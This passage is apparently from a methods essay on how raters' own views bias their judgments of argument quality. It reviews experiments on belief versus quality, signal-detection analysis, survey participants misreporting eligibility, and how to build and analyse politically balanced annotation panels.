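Greschner and colleagues randomly assigned the speaker's age and gender, and Weber and colleagues found that participants imagined old speakers as less educated and more conscientious than young ones. A word or two about an author can therefore change how readers picture them. A researcher could test whether this also changes ratings by giving sceptics the same measles argument and randomly telling them that its author is either a doctor who has always supported vaccination or a parent who used to have doubts. If readers' picture of the author explains part of the stance effect, sceptics should rate the argument higher, and closer to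 supporters' ratings, when they think the former doubter wrote it.

### Can a contradictory argument be good for its supporters?

Critics can fairly say that if quality is only whatever each reader finds in an argument, nobody can misjudge one. Suppose someone rewrites the measles argument so that it says in one place that babies are unprotected until they complete their injections, and in another that the first injection protects them fully. Many supporters might overlook the contradiction and still give the argument a 6. On this view, the argument is good for those supporters, and a sceptic who points out the contradiction is only reporting another perspective.

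Perspectivists do not have to accept that conclusion. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement comes from errors and ambiguous texts, though they did not try to estimate how much. El Baff and colleagues judge quality by an editorial's effect on readers in both camps, not just those who already agree with it. They rated an editorial highly only if it challenged both camps, or challenged one and reinforced the other, and only about one in twenty did. An editorial that reinforced its own side's views but had no effect on the other side counted as rather low in quality. This standard would still miss a contradiction that neither camp noticed.

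The more common reply is that only some aspects of quality depend on the reader. Researchers often rate cogency separately from effectiveness, which is whether the argument persuades its audience and therefore depends on who the audience is. An argument that contradicts itself does so for every reader, so readers should agree more about consistency, and perhaps about cogency in general, than about effectiveness.

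Agreement statistics give this reply only weak support. Romberg and colleagues calculated alpha for two collections of arguments that several groups had rated.

| Arguments and raters | Cogency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Online debates: experts | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Online debates: students | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Online debates: crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Mixed sources: experts | 0.18 | 0.27 |
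| Mixed sources: crowd workers | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Agreement on cogency was clearly higher only among the experts who rated online debates. The experts who rated the mixed collection agreed more about effectiveness. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) gives a wider range of figures for the experts on online debates. These experts agreed least about emotional appeal (0.26), as the reply predicts, but most about overall quality (0.51), the broadest and vaguest criterion.

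Differences between groups of raters were often larger than differences between criteria. The experts' and students' average scores for the overall quality of the same online argument differed by 0.69 points on a three-point scale. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, because Mirzakhmedova and colleagues simplified the definitions for the students.

The weak result for cogency may be due to how researchers define it. Under the experts' guidelines, a premise is acceptable "if you rationally think it is true" or see no reason to doubt it. A sceptic who doubts the measles argument's claim about immunity would be following the guidelines by marking it down. Cogency scores therefore reflect the reader's beliefs as well as qualities that don't depend on them, such as consistency, which none of the figures above measures separately. Experiments that deliberately make arguments inconsistent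 and compare the scores from each camp test the reply more directly.

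## How much of a rating is agreement and how much is the argument

If consistency does not depend on the reader, people who like an argument's conclusion and people who dislike it should both mark the argument down for contradicting itself. Experimenters can test this by writing better and worse arguments for the same conclusion, asking people how strongly they believe it, and having them rate the arguments. They can then calculate how many points argument quality and agreement each add to a rating, and whether both groups reward better arguments equally.

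### Three experiments on everyday arguments

The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann report three experiments of this kind in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (*Cognition*, 2025). They prepared arguments about ten disputed claims in American politics, and each participant saw arguments about eight of them. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence. One compared the rate of gun homicides in the United States with the average of 22 other wealthy countries. The bad arguments restated the claim in different words, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

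Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports a first experiment in which participants rated how true they thought each claim was and then rated the quality of one argument on each topic. A separate group of 49 Americans, mostly Democrats, had already compared good and bad arguments side by side to check that people considered the good ones better. Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large.

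People who have just stated their beliefs may think the researchers want them to use those beliefs in their ratings, so half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order did not seem to matter, and the results were the same as in the first experiment, although the second sample was much less educated.

The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half of its bad arguments appealed to authority, and the other half were inconsistent, giving evidence both for and against their conclusion. On each topic, the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions used almost the same sentences in a different order. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own leaning.

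Hedrih takes this to confirm that prior beliefs, rather than the argument itself, drove the ratings. That goes slightly too far, because a text with evidence on both sides leaves readers to decide which evidence matters more. Someone who thinks a woman's right to control her own body outweighs everything else on the list could reasonably conclude that the same sentences support legal abortion better than they support a ban.

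### Points for quality and points for agreement

*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures for a similar experiment with 152 Americans. Each person rated four good arguments, two inconsistent ones and two that relied on authority, all 75 words long. The inconsistent argument for legal abortion started with the harm to women who are denied abortions, then warned that abortion makes human lives seem disposable, and ended with women's bodily autonomy. The authority-based argument relied mainly on then-President Joe Biden's support for abortion rights.

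On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points above appeals to authority. The researchers found the second result somewhat surprising and speculated that readers overlook a contradiction when each statement is strong by itself. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.325 points, or 1.95 points over the six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true".

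In the 2025 follow-up by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, the 0.20 points for each step of belief add up to 1.2 from one end of the scale to the other, compared with the 0.68 points that separated good arguments from inconsistent ones. (The paper prints this multiplication as 0.29 × 6, but only 0.20 × 6 gives 1.2.)

The last column of the table gives the number of belief steps that are worth as much as the difference in quality.

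| Study | Arguments compared | Effect of quality | Effect of belief, end to end | Belief ÷ quality | Equivalent belief steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Good and authority-based | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Good and inconsistent | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Inconsistent and authority-based | 0.66 | 1.95 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
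| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | Good and inconsistent | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

### Does belief matter more than quality?

The title of the *Cognition* paper says that belief has a larger effect than argument quality, and this holds in every row of the table. How much larger depends on which arguments the researchers chose to compare. With the same 152 people and the same effect of belief, the ratio of the two effects ranges from 1.3 to 3.0. Including a worse argument than any of these, such as a text that only repeats that vaccines are good, might have brought the ratio below 1.

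The comparison also uses raters at opposite ends of the belief scale, and most pairs of raters are closer together than that. In the 2025 follow-up, the ratings of two people one step on either side of the midpoint would differ by 0.4 points, less than the 0.68-point difference between good and inconsistent arguments.

A fairer comparison would account for how common each belief and each type of argument is. It could measure how much belief and argument type each contribute to the variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If the beliefs of the 152 participants were spread evenly over the seven possible answers, belief would contribute about 0.42 to the variance and the type of argument about 0.37, so the two would matter almost equally. If half the participants had instead answered "extremely true" and half "extremely false", belief would contribute about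 0.95. Both distributions are invented, but they show that the result depends on the raters as well as the arguments. A panel of people with firm views will show a larger effect of belief than a sample of the general public, even if both groups rate arguments in the same way.

Only the effect of argument quality is clearly causal, because the researchers randomly assigned which arguments each person saw but did not assign beliefs. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step was to try to change people's beliefs directly.

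Some of the effect of belief may also come from disagreement about premises. The good argument for legal abortion, for instance, includes the premise that an unborn child has the potential for life only once it can survive outside the womb. Many opponents of abortion would reject that premise and could rate the argument lower for that reason, even if its conclusion did not influence them.

These objections affect the ranking of the two effects more than the finding that both exist. Deans-Browne and Singmann also state their conclusion more cautiously in the abstract, where they write that beliefs play "at least as large a role" as quality. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the 2024 experiment as the only replication of their paper and counts it as successful. Singmann and Deans-Browne also worked on that experiment, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful,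 preferably with arguments that vary more in quality.

### Do both camps reward better arguments?

Participants who agreed with a conclusion and those who disagreed with it preferred the good arguments by about the same amount. The researchers found no evidence of an interaction between belief and argument quality, either in 2024 (p = 0.65) or in the 2025 follow-up (p = 0.55). The table uses figures from the follow-up to show how many points higher each rating is than the one a firm disbeliever gives an inconsistent argument.

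| | Inconsistent argument | Good argument |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disbeliever in the conclusion | 0 | 0.68 |
| Firm believer in the conclusion | 1.20 | 1.88 |

Firm believers rate even the inconsistent argument about half a point higher than firm disbelievers rate the good one, so comparing scores from different groups can put the worse argument ahead. Within each group, however, the good argument scores 0.68 points higher. Both groups should therefore usually make the same choice when asked to pick between two arguments for the same conclusion.

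In this case, annotators' beliefs shift the level of their ratings more than the order, as the term b does in the rating equation. This also supports the idea that consistency is one aspect of quality that depends little on the reader.

But when two arguments take opposite sides, someone who firmly believes one conclusion and firmly rejects the other would, based on these figures, prefer an inconsistent argument for their own side to a good argument for the other side.

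However, the follow-up could have missed a real interaction. It had fewer than 900 ratings, all whole numbers from 1 to 6. A disbeliever who gives an inconsistent argument a 1 cannot rate a worse one any lower. If this happens often, the ratings will understate the gap disbelievers see between good and bad arguments, which could hide a tendency for disbelievers to distinguish between them more sharply than believers do.

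### How the choice of model can create an interaction

In a 2023 analysis of similar data, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that strong believers were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They found this interaction only with signal detection and two categories of rating, not with a linear model.

Sorting ratings into two categories is one reason the results can differ. Suppose a vaccine supporter gives a good argument for vaccination a 4 and a bad one a 3, while a sceptic gives them 2 and 1. Both raters separate the arguments by one point, so a linear model shows no interaction between the rater's view and the argument's quality. But if the researcher counts ratings of 4 and above as "good" and the rest as "bad", only the supporter appears to distinguish between the arguments.

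Signal detection is meant to correct for this. It assumes that a rater's impressions of good arguments form a bell curve, and that impressions of bad arguments form a bell curve of the same width with a lower average. It also assumes that the rater calls an argument good if the impression passes some threshold. From the percentages of good and bad arguments that pass, the researcher calculates d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two averages. A d′ of 0 means that the rater can't tell the two kinds apart.

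This calculation can turn equal gaps into unequal ones. In the following invented example, both camps approve of good arguments at a rate 20 percentage points higher than bad ones.

| | Good arguments approved | Bad arguments approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 97% | 77% | 1.14 |
| Sceptics | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |

In a bell curve, few cases lie far from the middle, so going from 77% to 97% takes a larger change in impressions than going from 30% to 50%. By this measure, supporters are more than twice as good at telling the arguments apart. That result depends on the bell curves describing their impressions correctly. If supporters' impressions vary less than sceptics' do, the formula can give supporters a higher score even when their judgment is no better.

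Neither model is obviously right. The linear model assumes that going from 1 to 2 means as much as going from 4 to 5, and people may not use the scale that way. Signal detection avoids that assumption, but in this analysis it treated a 4 and a 6 as the same. A model that keeps all six ratings and estimates the distances between them would be a better test than either.

Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote that discrimination between good and bad arguments improved with the strength of participants' beliefs, so "strong believers" could mean people with firm views on either side or people who agree with the conclusion. If firm views help on both sides, supporters and sceptics of equal conviction would still reward quality equally. If agreement helps, supporters would separate good from bad arguments for vaccination more sharply than sceptics would, and the ranking of arguments by their average rating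 across both camps would come mostly from the supporters. The second reading seems more likely because they called the direction of the result unexpected. A benefit from agreement would be unexpected because, in experiments with formal logic, people can be worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they find the conclusions believable.

### Irrelevant reasons and better reasoners

Studies that use signal detection do not always find an interaction. *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) used it in three experiments with 40, 118 and 173 students and found no reliable difference between the students' discrimination on arguments they agreed with and on arguments they disagreed with.

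The students read one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and whether television violence causes real violence, and decided whether each argument's reason supported its claim. In the unsound arguments, the reason was irrelevant to the claim. One unsound argument, for example, was that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows as they watch. Wolfe and Kurby chose reasons that were acceptable in themselves, so that the students had less cause to reject an argument because of a false premise.

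Belief still affected the answers by shifting students' threshold for accepting an argument. Wolfe and Kurby illustrate this with two hypothetical students, one who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, and another who accepts 60% and 20%. Both have a d′ of 1.09, so they are equally good at telling the arguments apart, but the second is stricter. The actual participants were stricter when they disbelieved the claim and more lenient when they believed it, whether or not the reason was relevant. In the second experiment, students with neutral views were no better at spotting irrelevant reasons than students with strong views.

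The students weren't very good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. In the first experiment, d′ for television violence was 0.45 for arguments that it causes real violence and 0.82 for arguments that it does not. A student with a d′ of 0.82 who accepts half of all the arguments would accept about 66% of the sound ones and 34% of the unsound ones. A starker contrast in quality might therefore not reverse the finding that belief matters more, because raters can mark down an argument with an irrelevant reason only if they notice the flaw, however obvious it is to the researcher who wrote the argument.

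In Wolfe and Kurby's third experiment, students who did better on questions from a law school admission test were also better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but their beliefs shifted their threshold for judging an argument sound about as much as other students' beliefs did. This suggests that recruiting skilled reasoners as raters would not reduce the effect of belief on ratings.

Results from an older test are more hopeful. For the Argument Evaluation Test, published in 1997, Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked people for their beliefs on 23 topics, including gun control, taxes and speed limits. Participants then read a short argument, counterargument and rebuttal on each topic, and rated the rebuttal. Eight philosophy experts had also rated the rebuttals, so Stanovich and West could estimate how closely each person's ratings followed the experts' ratings and how closely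 they followed the person's own beliefs.

Beliefs predicted the ratings better than the experts' judgments did. This comparison also depends on the materials, because expert ratings can predict little if the rebuttals are all of similar quality. But people whose ratings followed the experts' more closely were less influenced by their beliefs. Wolfe and Kurby found something similar only for arguments in favour of spanking, in two of their three experiments. The tasks were different, since judging a rebuttal involves more than deciding whether a single reason is relevant. On this evidence, researchers can expect skilled raters to be more accurate, but not necessarily neutral.

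### When the two camps prefer different arguments

Average ratings of good and bad arguments can also hide disagreements about particular arguments. Yousefi, Echterbeck and colleagues, in *Reducing Negative Attitudes Towards Immigrants* (2025), found such a disagreement among 349 British adults. They randomly assigned each participant to read a story and a statistical text, either both in favour of immigrants or both against them. They had pretested the texts and kept only those rated as strong, so their study cannot compare the effects of belief and argument quality.

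People rated the texts on a scale from 1 to 5. For each extra point on a measure of negative attitudes towards immigrants, ratings of anti-immigrant texts rose by 0.48 and ratings of pro-immigrant texts fell by 0.50. Two people on opposite sides of the attitude scale, each one point from the middle, would therefore differ by about one point in their rating of the same text.

The two groups also ranked the texts in favour of immigrants differently. People with positive attitudes towards immigrants thought the statistics were stronger than the story, while people with negative attitudes thought the opposite. Ratings of the two texts against immigrants showed no such reversal.

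The stories concerned culture and assimilation and the statistics concerned crime, so the reversal may have occurred because people with negative attitudes doubted the crime figures in particular, not statistics in general. The sample also included few people with strongly negative attitudes. Even so, the two camps disagreed about which of two strong arguments for the same conclusion was stronger.

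## How balanced panels are built and what balancing removes

The researchers could detect the disagreement over the immigration texts because they had measured each participant's attitudes, which few collections of ratings include. Comparing arguments from both sides of an issue requires finding out where each rater stands and deciding how much weight to give each camp. A balanced panel gives the camps equal weight, but equal numbers alone do not guarantee a fair comparison.

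### Drawing the line between the camps

A researcher first needs an exact claim for raters to agree or disagree with. A topic such as vaccination is not enough, because a parent can favour vaccinating children against measles but oppose a law that requires it. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, turned each topic into two opposing statements, such as that flu vaccination should or should not be mandatory. If the arguments are about a mandate but the researcher sorts raters by whether they think vaccines are safe, some raters counted as supporters will oppose the mandate.

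Researchers often sort raters by party or ideology instead. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, recruited equal numbers of American liberals and conservatives to label sentences about the minimum wage and cloning. Ideology probably predicts people's views on the minimum wage well, but their views on cloning less well. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, compared workers' annotations on specific topics with their opinions on the same topics, so they did not have to infer those opinions from ideology.

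One question with an 11-point scale can record both the direction and the strength of a rater's stance. Strength matters because equal numbers of supporters and sceptics can still have unequal biases. Suppose agreeing with an argument raises a rater's score for it by 0.2 points for each step between the rater's stance and the midpoint of 6. If supporters average 10 and sceptics average 4, agreement raises supporters' scores by 0.8 points and sceptics' by only 0.4. The researcher could look for firmer sceptics or milder supporters, though either may be hard to find.

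Matching the camps on age and education prevents differences in either from being mistaken for an effect of stance. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues balanced their groups by gender as well as politics, but the conservative men were still older on average than the other groups. These men also labelled more sentences as arguments, but the team tested whether age explained this and found that it did not. Matching can also make a camp less typical. If most sceptics in a country left school early, a panel of sceptics with university degrees would poorly represent sceptics there. An unmatched panel is therefore better for learning what each camp thinks.

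Leaving out undecided people makes the camps clearer, but a campaign may care most about them. Assigning them to whichever side they lean towards makes the camps look more alike. A third option is to keep them as a separate group whose congruence is 0, so that any number can join without unbalancing the panel. Their ratings should not be used to settle disagreements between the camps, though, because Wolfe and Kurby's neutral students were no better than the others at spotting irrelevant reasons, and people may choose the midpoint because they don't care or would rather not say.

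### When to ask about stance, and whether to believe the answer

The political scientist Matthew Blackwell and colleagues (2025) describe a dilemma about when to ask such questions. Stating their party first may make people judge what follows in a more partisan way, but if the question comes last, what they have read may change their answer.

Asking annotators for their stance after they rate the arguments can distort the measured effect of stance. Suppose the measles argument persuades a few sceptics, who also rate it highly. A researcher who asks about stance afterwards will count them as supporters, and only the less impressed sceptics will remain in the sceptic group. The gap between the two groups' ratings will then look larger than it would have if the researcher had asked about stance first.

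Deans-Browne and Singmann varied the order and found no apparent difference. Still, a separate survey some weeks earlier, like the one Edwards and Smith used, reduces both risks. It also removes a reason to lie, because people who take paid surveys sometimes claim to be whoever the researcher is looking for.

Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, first asked 1,108 Mechanical Turk workers about themselves when nothing depended on the answers, and 7% said they owned a kayak. Two months later, the researchers offered the same people a paid survey for kayak owners. Of the 146 who completed it, 83% had changed their earlier answer to get in. When the survey asked about kayaks but was open to everyone, 4% changed their answer. In a survey restricted to women, 25% of those who completed it had changed their answer.

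People also misreport whether they are vaccinated. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (2019), Lynch, Joffe and colleagues offered 2,275 American adults money to take a short survey and randomly varied who qualified. When eligibility didn't depend on a recent flu vaccination, 52% reported having had one. That rose to 62% to 63% when people needed a vaccination to qualify, and fell to 42% to 47% when it would disqualify them. The researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of ineligible people lied. Offering $20 instead of $5 made no clear difference, so paying less may not reduce lying.

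Lying about one's views to join a study distorts the smaller camp's panel most. If 900 supporters and 100 sceptics saw an advertisement for vaccine sceptics, and 20% of the supporters pretended to qualify, the researcher would get 100 real sceptics and 180 false ones, so 64% of the panel would be impostors. If 20% of the sceptics lied in response to an advertisement for supporters, that panel would have 900 real supporters and only 20 false ones. Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) likewise found that impostors can make up a large share of the responses when a study seeks a rare group.

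Impostors can make the stance effect look smaller or larger. A supporter who poses as a sceptic but rates honestly brings the two camps' scores closer together, while one who rates as they imagine a sceptic would may push them apart. Lynch and colleagues found a hint of the second behaviour in answers to questions about childhood vaccines, scored from 1 (most hesitant) to 5. When qualifying did not depend on flu vaccination, people who reported a recent flu vaccination averaged 3.87 and those who did not averaged 3.58. When people had to deny a vaccination to qualify, the researchers estimated that about 13% of those who denied one were lying. If the liars had answered the other questions honestly, the people who denied a vaccination should have averaged about 3.62. They averaged 3.43, though the difference between 3.43 and 3.58 could be chance (p = 0.06).

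Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about people's characteristics in one survey and later inviting only those who qualify. Researchers can then repeat the question as a check. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, recruited Democrats and Republicans through the survey platform Prolific, asked for their party again, and excluded 102 people whose answers did not match. Prolific lets researchers reject a participant for such a mismatch only if they repeated Prolific's question word for word, because people may honestly answer a reworded question differently. On an 11-point stance scale, a move from 2 to 9 between surveys is probably a reason to exclude someone, but a move from 3 to 4 is not.

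Some participants may also let a chatbot do the task, so a panel may have fewer sceptics than its records show. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a person, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Tools that examine written answers can't detect chatbot use when raters only choose a number.

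### Giving every rater both sides

Each rater should see arguments from both sides, in random order, so that the researcher can tell leniency from bias.

Each argument also needs equal numbers of ratings from the two camps. A panel of 50 supporters and 50 sceptics can still produce a lopsided score if seven supporters and three sceptics rate an argument. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues divided 1,013 people into liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men, and randomly gave each person one of four sets of instructions. For each set of instructions, one person from each group labelled each of the 600 sentences, giving 16 labels per sentence.

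The survey software was supposed to distribute the sentences evenly, but it also counted sentences it had shown to people who then quit, so the team had to check for gaps by hand and recruit replacements. Replacements may not restore the balance if sceptics who dislike arguments for vaccination are the most likely to quit, because those who stay will be more tolerant of such arguments than sceptics in general.

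### What cancels and what remains

In the equation for a rating, agreement adds b points and disagreement subtracts b. Averaged over a panel, the effect is:

bias in the average = (share who agree − share who disagree) × b

Suppose 70% of a panel supports vaccination, 30% opposes it, and b is 0.6. Arguments for vaccination gain (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.24 points, and arguments against it lose 0.24. Two equally good arguments on opposite sides will therefore appear to differ by 0.48 points.

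| Supporters and sceptics | Argument for | Argument against | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| 70% and 30% | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% and 10% | +0.48 | −0.48 | 0.96 |

The false gap affects only comparisons between sides, since arguments on the same side all gain or lose the same amount.

Recording each rater's stance matters more than getting exactly equal numbers, because a researcher who knows the stances can correct an unequal panel afterwards by averaging each camp separately and then averaging the two results. The corrected average is less precise when the camps are unequal. If ratings within each camp have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.25 with five supporters and five sceptics, 0.28 with seven and three, and 0.42 with nine and one.

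Neither equal recruitment nor this correction helps if one camp is more biased than the other. Suppose b is 0.8 for supporters and 0.4 for sceptics. On a 50/50 panel, an argument for vaccination gains (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2 points and an argument against it loses 0.2. This creates a false gap of 0.4 points between the two arguments, equal to the difference between the two biases.

The ratings alone are not enough to calculate each camp's bias, because they give two equations with three unknowns (the true difference in quality between the arguments and the bias of each camp). Supporters' preference for the argument for vaccination equals the true difference plus twice their own bias, and sceptics' preference for the same argument equals the true difference minus twice their own bias.

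But as long as neither camp favours the other's arguments, the true difference lies somewhere between their two answers, because supporters overstate the case for the vaccination argument and sceptics understate it. In the larger experiment by Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, for example, 641 Democrats and 619 Republicans read short statements and rated from 0 to 1 how far they agreed that each was an argument. These are the average answers for two statements that leaned Democratic and two that leaned Republican.

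| | Democratic-leaning | Republican-leaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Republicans | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Both camps, weighted equally | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In the balanced average, the Democratic-leaning statements score 0.17 higher. Leaving chance aside, the true difference could be anything from 0.06, if only the Democrats were biased, to 0.28, if only the Republicans were. Even the Republicans rated the Democratic-leaning statements slightly higher, so the ranking doesn't depend on the camps being equally biased. The ranking is also plausible because one of the Republican-leaning statements said that abortion is immoral and against the country's values but offered hardly any reason. When the camps disagree about which side's texts are better, as they did in the 1979 capital punishment experiment, the range runs from negative to positive,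 and a balanced average cannot show which texts are better.

Balancing also does not remove differences in how people on the same side judge arguments. Some vaccine sceptics distrust drug companies and others fear side effects, and the two groups may rank arguments differently, so a panel's results can depend on which sceptics it includes. In the study by Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, conservative men agreed less with the other groups than those groups did with one another. The proportion of sentences that conservative women labelled as arguments was closer to liberal men's than to conservative men's. Two panels that were each half conservative could therefore give different results if the conservatives were mostly men in one and mostly women in the other.

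### How many raters a panel needs

A researcher who wants to know how differently two camps rate arguments for vaccination has to allow for differences between people in the same camp. If individuals' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each camp, and each camp has n raters, then:

standard error of the difference = √(0.8²/n + 0.8²/n)

The standard error of the difference between the camps is 0.8 with two raters a side, as in a four-person panel, and 0.16 with 50 a side. If b is 0.6, the camps differ by 1.2 points, which is one and a half standard errors in the small panel and seven and a half in the large one. The small panel is even weaker than that suggests, because four people also give a poor estimate of how much people vary. Its 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.4 points either way on a 1-to-7 scale.

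Having the same few people rate more arguments barely helps, because it averages out their momentary slips but not the ways they differ from others in their camp. The table gives the standard error when noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to every rating.

| Raters in each camp | 1 argument each | 10 arguments each | 100 arguments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
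| 50 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

A panel with two raters per side who each read 100 arguments produces 400 ratings and a standard error of 0.81. With fifty raters per side who each read one argument, the panel produces only 100 ratings but has a smaller standard error of 0.26.

Using more arguments helps show whether a result holds beyond the particular texts tested. A study with two arguments for vaccination and two against can compare those four texts, but it can't show that arguments for vaccination are generally better, however many people rate them.

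Scores for individual arguments are also unstable when few people rate them. Gretz and colleagues had ten annotators judge each argument, then split the annotators into two groups of five and calculated a separate set of scores from each group's answers. The two sets correlated at only 0.42. When Toledo and colleagues made the same comparison with groups of at least seven, the correlation was 0.53.

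### Analysing the ratings

A mixed model, the usual way to analyse such data, estimates the parts of the rating equation together:

rating = overall average + argument's quality + rater's leniency + (b + rater's own deviation from b) × congruence + noise

The argument and rater terms are random effects, so the model treats these arguments and raters as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. It also pulls the estimated quality of an argument with only a few ratings towards the average, so one enthusiastic rater cannot put that argument at the top.

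The rater's own deviation from b is easy to leave out. Without it, the model allows for raters who are generally harsh but assumes that agreement affects everyone's ratings equally. Ratings from two unusually partisan supporters who each rated 100 arguments would then look like strong evidence about supporters in general.

A mixed model cannot solve the problem of unequal biases, because it fits the data equally well whether one side's arguments are better or its supporters are more biased. Researchers should therefore report each camp's average and number of raters alongside the combined score. Readers can then see whether both camps prefer the same arguments and work out the limits of the combined score.

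The number of raters should also suit the statistical model. *Whose truth is it anyway?* recruited 2,000 people in each country, a sample size calculated for a simpler analysis of one sentence at a time. The study later used a model that combined the sentences, and the paper acknowledges that the original calculation did not fully match it.

### Changing the question instead of the panel

Researchers can also try to reduce the effect of stance on each rating. Toledo and colleagues did this by having people choose between two arguments for the same side. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.42 for these choices and 0.1 when people judged arguments one at a time. In 75% of pairs, annotators preferred the argument with the higher individual score.

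The comparison overstates how much pairing improves agreement, though. Toledo and colleagues paired only arguments whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, so many of the choices were easier than choices between random pairs would be. They also asked annotators who saw one argument for their own judgment, but asked those who saw two which one most people would prefer. That difference in wording may explain some of the extra agreement.

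*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (2023) found that pairwise comparisons classified texts more accurately than a majority vote in most of the conditions it tested where the task was subjective, and were less prone to inflating bias. But raters have to be able to see the difference they are judging. Palomino and colleagues found that people could tell which of two texts was more one-sided when the contrast was extreme, but needed some training to notice subtler contrasts.

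A simpler approach is to tell annotators to ignore their own views. Toledo and colleagues included this instruction in their question about single arguments, and Gretz and colleagues used similar wording. Neither team gave some annotators a version without the instruction, so we can't tell from their data whether it helped. In other experiments, raters favoured their own side despite being told to judge only the reasoning, which suggests that the instruction does not help much.

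Hiding who is speaking also did not help in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, where some participants saw a party's name next to its statement and others saw only "X". Hiding the name did not reduce the effect of participants' ideological distance from the party on how accurately they identified its position. However, that effect was very small to begin with, so the experiment was a weak test.

The instructions for a task can matter more. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues adapted four sets of guidelines from earlier research for the same 600 sentences. The first asked annotators to find opinionated claims, whatever the topic. The second required a claim that clearly supported or opposed something about the topic, the third also required evidence or reasoning, and the fourth accepted only evidence. Liberals and conservatives differed significantly under every set except the first.

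The first set of guidelines may have worked better because annotators did not have to consider which side a sentence was on. But agreement between individuals was low under those guidelines too, so the annotators disagreed without dividing along political lines. The task was also to recognise arguments, and judging only whether a text makes a claim doesn't measure how good its reasons are.

Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm asked participants to judge the statements and then predict the average answer of about 1,000 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants gave each prediction as a range, and the researchers used its midpoint. The median judgments of Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.15 for the Democratic-leaning statements and 0.14 for the Republican-leaning ones, but their predictions differed by only 0.02 and 0.01. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy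 had no noticeable effect.

To check whether participants had just guessed the middle of the scale, the researchers asked another 330 people to predict each party's answers separately. The two sets of predictions moved in opposite directions, which shows that people were thinking about how each party would respond. But they exaggerated how partisan the parties were, especially how harshly Republicans would judge Democratic-leaning statements.

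These mistakes pulled the predictions towards the middle. With the camps weighted equally, the Democratic-leaning statements were ahead by 0.17 when people gave their own judgments and by 0.08 when they predicted other people's. Asking for predictions almost removed the gap between the camps, but it also removed about half of the difference between the statements.

Asking for predictions instead of judgments is a reasonable trade for a small panel. When the researchers drew random samples from their data, predictions were closer than judgments to the average of all participants if each statement had fewer than 19 annotators. If all the annotators belonged to one party, predictions were better for samples of up to about 40. With 50 annotators from each side, a researcher is better off asking for their own judgments. The researchers tested only statements on which the parties had disagreed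 in a pilot study, so the benefit of predictions may be smaller on less divisive topics.

### Averaging or requiring support from both camps

Politically balanced fact-checking crowds have equal numbers of people from the left and the right judge whether a news story is accurate, and their ratings are typically averaged. A stricter rule is to accept only what both sides rate highly. For arguments, this amounts to scoring each one by the lower of the two sides' average ratings, which can lead to a different selection than averaging all the ratings together.

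| | Supporters | Sceptics | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles argument | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.50 | 3.0 |
| Mother's testimony | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.0 |

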